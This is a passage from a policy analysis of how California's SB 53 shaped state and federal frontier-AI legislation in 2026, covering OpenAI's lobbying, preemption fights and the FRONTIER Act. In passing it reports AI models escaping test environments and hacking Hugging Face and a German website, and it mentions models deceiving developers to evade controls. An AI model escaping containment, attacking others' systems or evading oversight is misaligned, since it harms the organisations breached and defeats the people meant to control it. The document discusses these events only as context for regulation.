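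Lehane argued that differing laws would be hard to enforce and would use up money that developers, especially start-ups, could spend on safety. He said matching laws would make a federal law easier to pass, which would in turn give the United States a basis for leading an international system. He also said that democratic governments, not only AI companies, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety.

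OpenAI had come to accept some state duties, but its view of how far states should go had not changed. Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond the core elements and repeated his 2025 view that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode was unimpressed by the new name. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote, according to The Next Web. States have long copied one another's laws, including California's privacy law. OpenAI's version is distinctive because the company also asks states to stop at an agreed point.

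On 21 August, a month after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go further and apply SB 53 to models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI made the request because no disclosure rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, which it had revealed voluntarily. California's legislative session was then in its final days.

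In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a less flattering explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its 2025 letter to Newsom, it had used the burden on small companies as an argument for fewer state rules.

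Kimura's objection is weaker as long as SB 53 keeps its revenue threshold, since companies with revenue below $500 million have few duties under the law. He was partly concerned that the rules might eventually apply to more companies. A monitoring duty could still favor OpenAI over a competitor just above the threshold, which would have to build systems that OpenAI already had. But the duty would also fill a gap in the law, and Kimura accepted that it could do both.

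Other critics pointed to OpenAI's record. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at the company and now leads an institute that promotes outside verification of AI, wrote that some companies asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also helped fund a political group that targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

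OpenAI has since supported four more California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. These positions would place burdens on OpenAI itself. Its support makes it harder for other companies to argue that laws like SB 53 are unworkable, but it doesn't show how strict a national law should be.

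Anthropic had also backed SB 53, but in October a federal bill it was privately circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

The first federal proposal to resemble SB 53 came from Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium. Her plan, which dates from December 2025 or earlier, would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. According to a summary from her office, it would also preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which would end California's power to impose similar duties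 itself.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a similar approach in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to publish frameworks and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports. It would also use SB 53's deadlines for incident reports, but the reports would go to CAISI. DLA Piper found that these sections "borrow heavily" from the state laws.

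The draft was stronger than SB 53 in several ways. Large developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate, starting within a year and then every six months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers would have to report critical incidents even when nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft was weaker on other points. Developers would not have to report a model that deceived them to evade controls. The whistleblower section covered contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but it protected only reports of violations of federal law, not warnings about dangers that broke no law.

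In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and separately listed a California law on training data as one it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not make this distinction. Either way, California could no longer enforce SB 53, although state attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

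Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make it harmful overall. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward". The White House disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), even though its own March framework had asked Congress to override state laws.

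On 23 July the sponsors and four other members from both parties introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its threshold for large developers is based mainly on AI spending. A company with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would count as a large developer, whereas SB 53 would give it only basic duties. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

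The preemption clause in this version was narrower. According to the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their powers over areas such as children's safety and government purchasing. According to a later release from Trahan's office, this persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, to support the bill.

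SB 53 would still lose most of its duties. California could argue that they weren't "new", since they were already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. The state's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. There could also be a gap in protection, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the preemption clause doesn't keep state rules in force until then.

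### Copying a law in order to replace it

Supporters of SB 53 expected it to lead to a federal law, while its opponents warned that it would lead to preemption. The Obernolte-Trahan bills would have done both, because a federal bill can copy California's requirements for developers and still let only the federal government enforce them.

After the 2025 Senate vote, anyone who wanted preemption had to offer federal duties in exchange. SB 53 was a convenient source for those duties because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all welcomed it. The spread of similar state laws also gave sponsors a reason to override them. The FRONTIER Act would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a summary of the bill reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

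Such a bargain could leave Californians safer at first. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo annual audits and to report a loss of control even if it caused no injury. That requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not.

Preemption would become a problem when the federal rules proved inadequate, as OpenAI's August request illustrates. Under the June draft, California could not have required developers to monitor models during training, because that would regulate development. Under the July bill, it could not have added a new duty to report escaped models, though it might have been able to require better security. If Congress then took years to act, as it has with privacy, the gap would remain until it did. OpenAI supported states moving ahead of Congress but also praised a draft that would have stopped them for three years, and these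 positions are compatible only if Congress keeps its own law up to date.

### The bills of late 2026

The July bill made little progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar still appeared far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

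*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three proposals in the next round would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that set a federal floor, so states could go further (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The other two followed by early December: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act.

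| Proposal | Duties compared with SB 53 | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Similar disclosures; adds outside verification and wider incident reports, but omits model deception | Bars laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar disclosures; adds audits, outside verification of the biggest developers and emergency federal orders | Bars new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Introduced on 23 July; not passed |
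| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Adds outside verification, federal power to block models and a risk category for self-improving AI; sets no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in force | No Republican sponsor; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Requires federal approval before release, with outside verification | Leaves stronger laws in force | Senate bill; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Adds federal safety standards, government testers inside companies and liability for harm to third parties | Leaves stronger laws in force | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

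All three later proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models, a power SB 53 does not give California. If Congress passed any of them, the national standard would be considerably stronger than the law that supposedly inspired it.

Changing the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor addressed the main objection to the earlier bills, but it may have made the FRONTIER Act harder to pass. Obernolte, who had led the July version, did not sponsor the new one, although Trahan said they were still talking. Congress's privacy bill had failed in 2022 over the same choice between a floor and a ceiling. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help supporters of a floor, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

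California may adopt stricter rules before then. On 18 November the state published a report, commissioned by Newsom, that called for emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors at AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. A federal floor would allow both measures. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would rule out compulsory outside monitors. Shutdown orders do not fall clearly within any of its three protected areas, so developers would probably ask a court to decide whether the state could issue them.

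### Other causes of the 2026 bills

SB 53 gave Congress text to copy, but it doesn't explain why so many members wanted to legislate in 2026. AI models had become much more capable. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find serious software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reported that Mythos had found thousands across major operating systems. The White House then briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, but settled in June on a voluntary program. Bullock called the change in the policy debate after Mythos remarkable, particularly among Trump officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI.

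The June draft appeared less than two months after Mythos, so the model plausibly explains its timing. Mythos can't explain Blackburn's earlier plan, which already combined preemption with duties like SB 53's. Her plan is the best evidence that state frontier laws had some influence in Congress before the alarming events of 2026, although it's unclear from the plan whether she drew more on California's law or New York's.

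Security incidents added to the pressure over the summer. One supporter of the July FRONTIER Act cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the public learned in early September that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Irwin also reports that half of Congress was on recess while the revelations were coming out, which limits how much pressure they could have added.

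AI workers also influenced Congress. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Rep. George Whitesides's office described a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to that statement. SB 53 has no provisions on self-improving AI, so it is unlikely to be the source of the self-improvement measures in the revised FRONTIER Act or of the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how quickly models become more capable.

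SB 53 probably did more to shape the disclosure rules in these bills than to put frontier safety on Congress's agenda. The bills' published frameworks, 50-casualty threshold and much of their incident reporting closely follow the state laws. Their newer provisions, such as federal approval before release and limits on self-improvement, address dangers that became prominent in 2026. Even without SB 53, Congress would probably have considered some kind of frontier bill after Mythos, and it could have drawn on New York's original act, the EU Code or Anthropic's proposal.

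The executive branch had also begun to act without Congress. In October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. By early December, it had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. California is unlikely to have been the main reason for these actions, because SB 53 requires no audits and the White House had spent the previous year attacking state AI laws.
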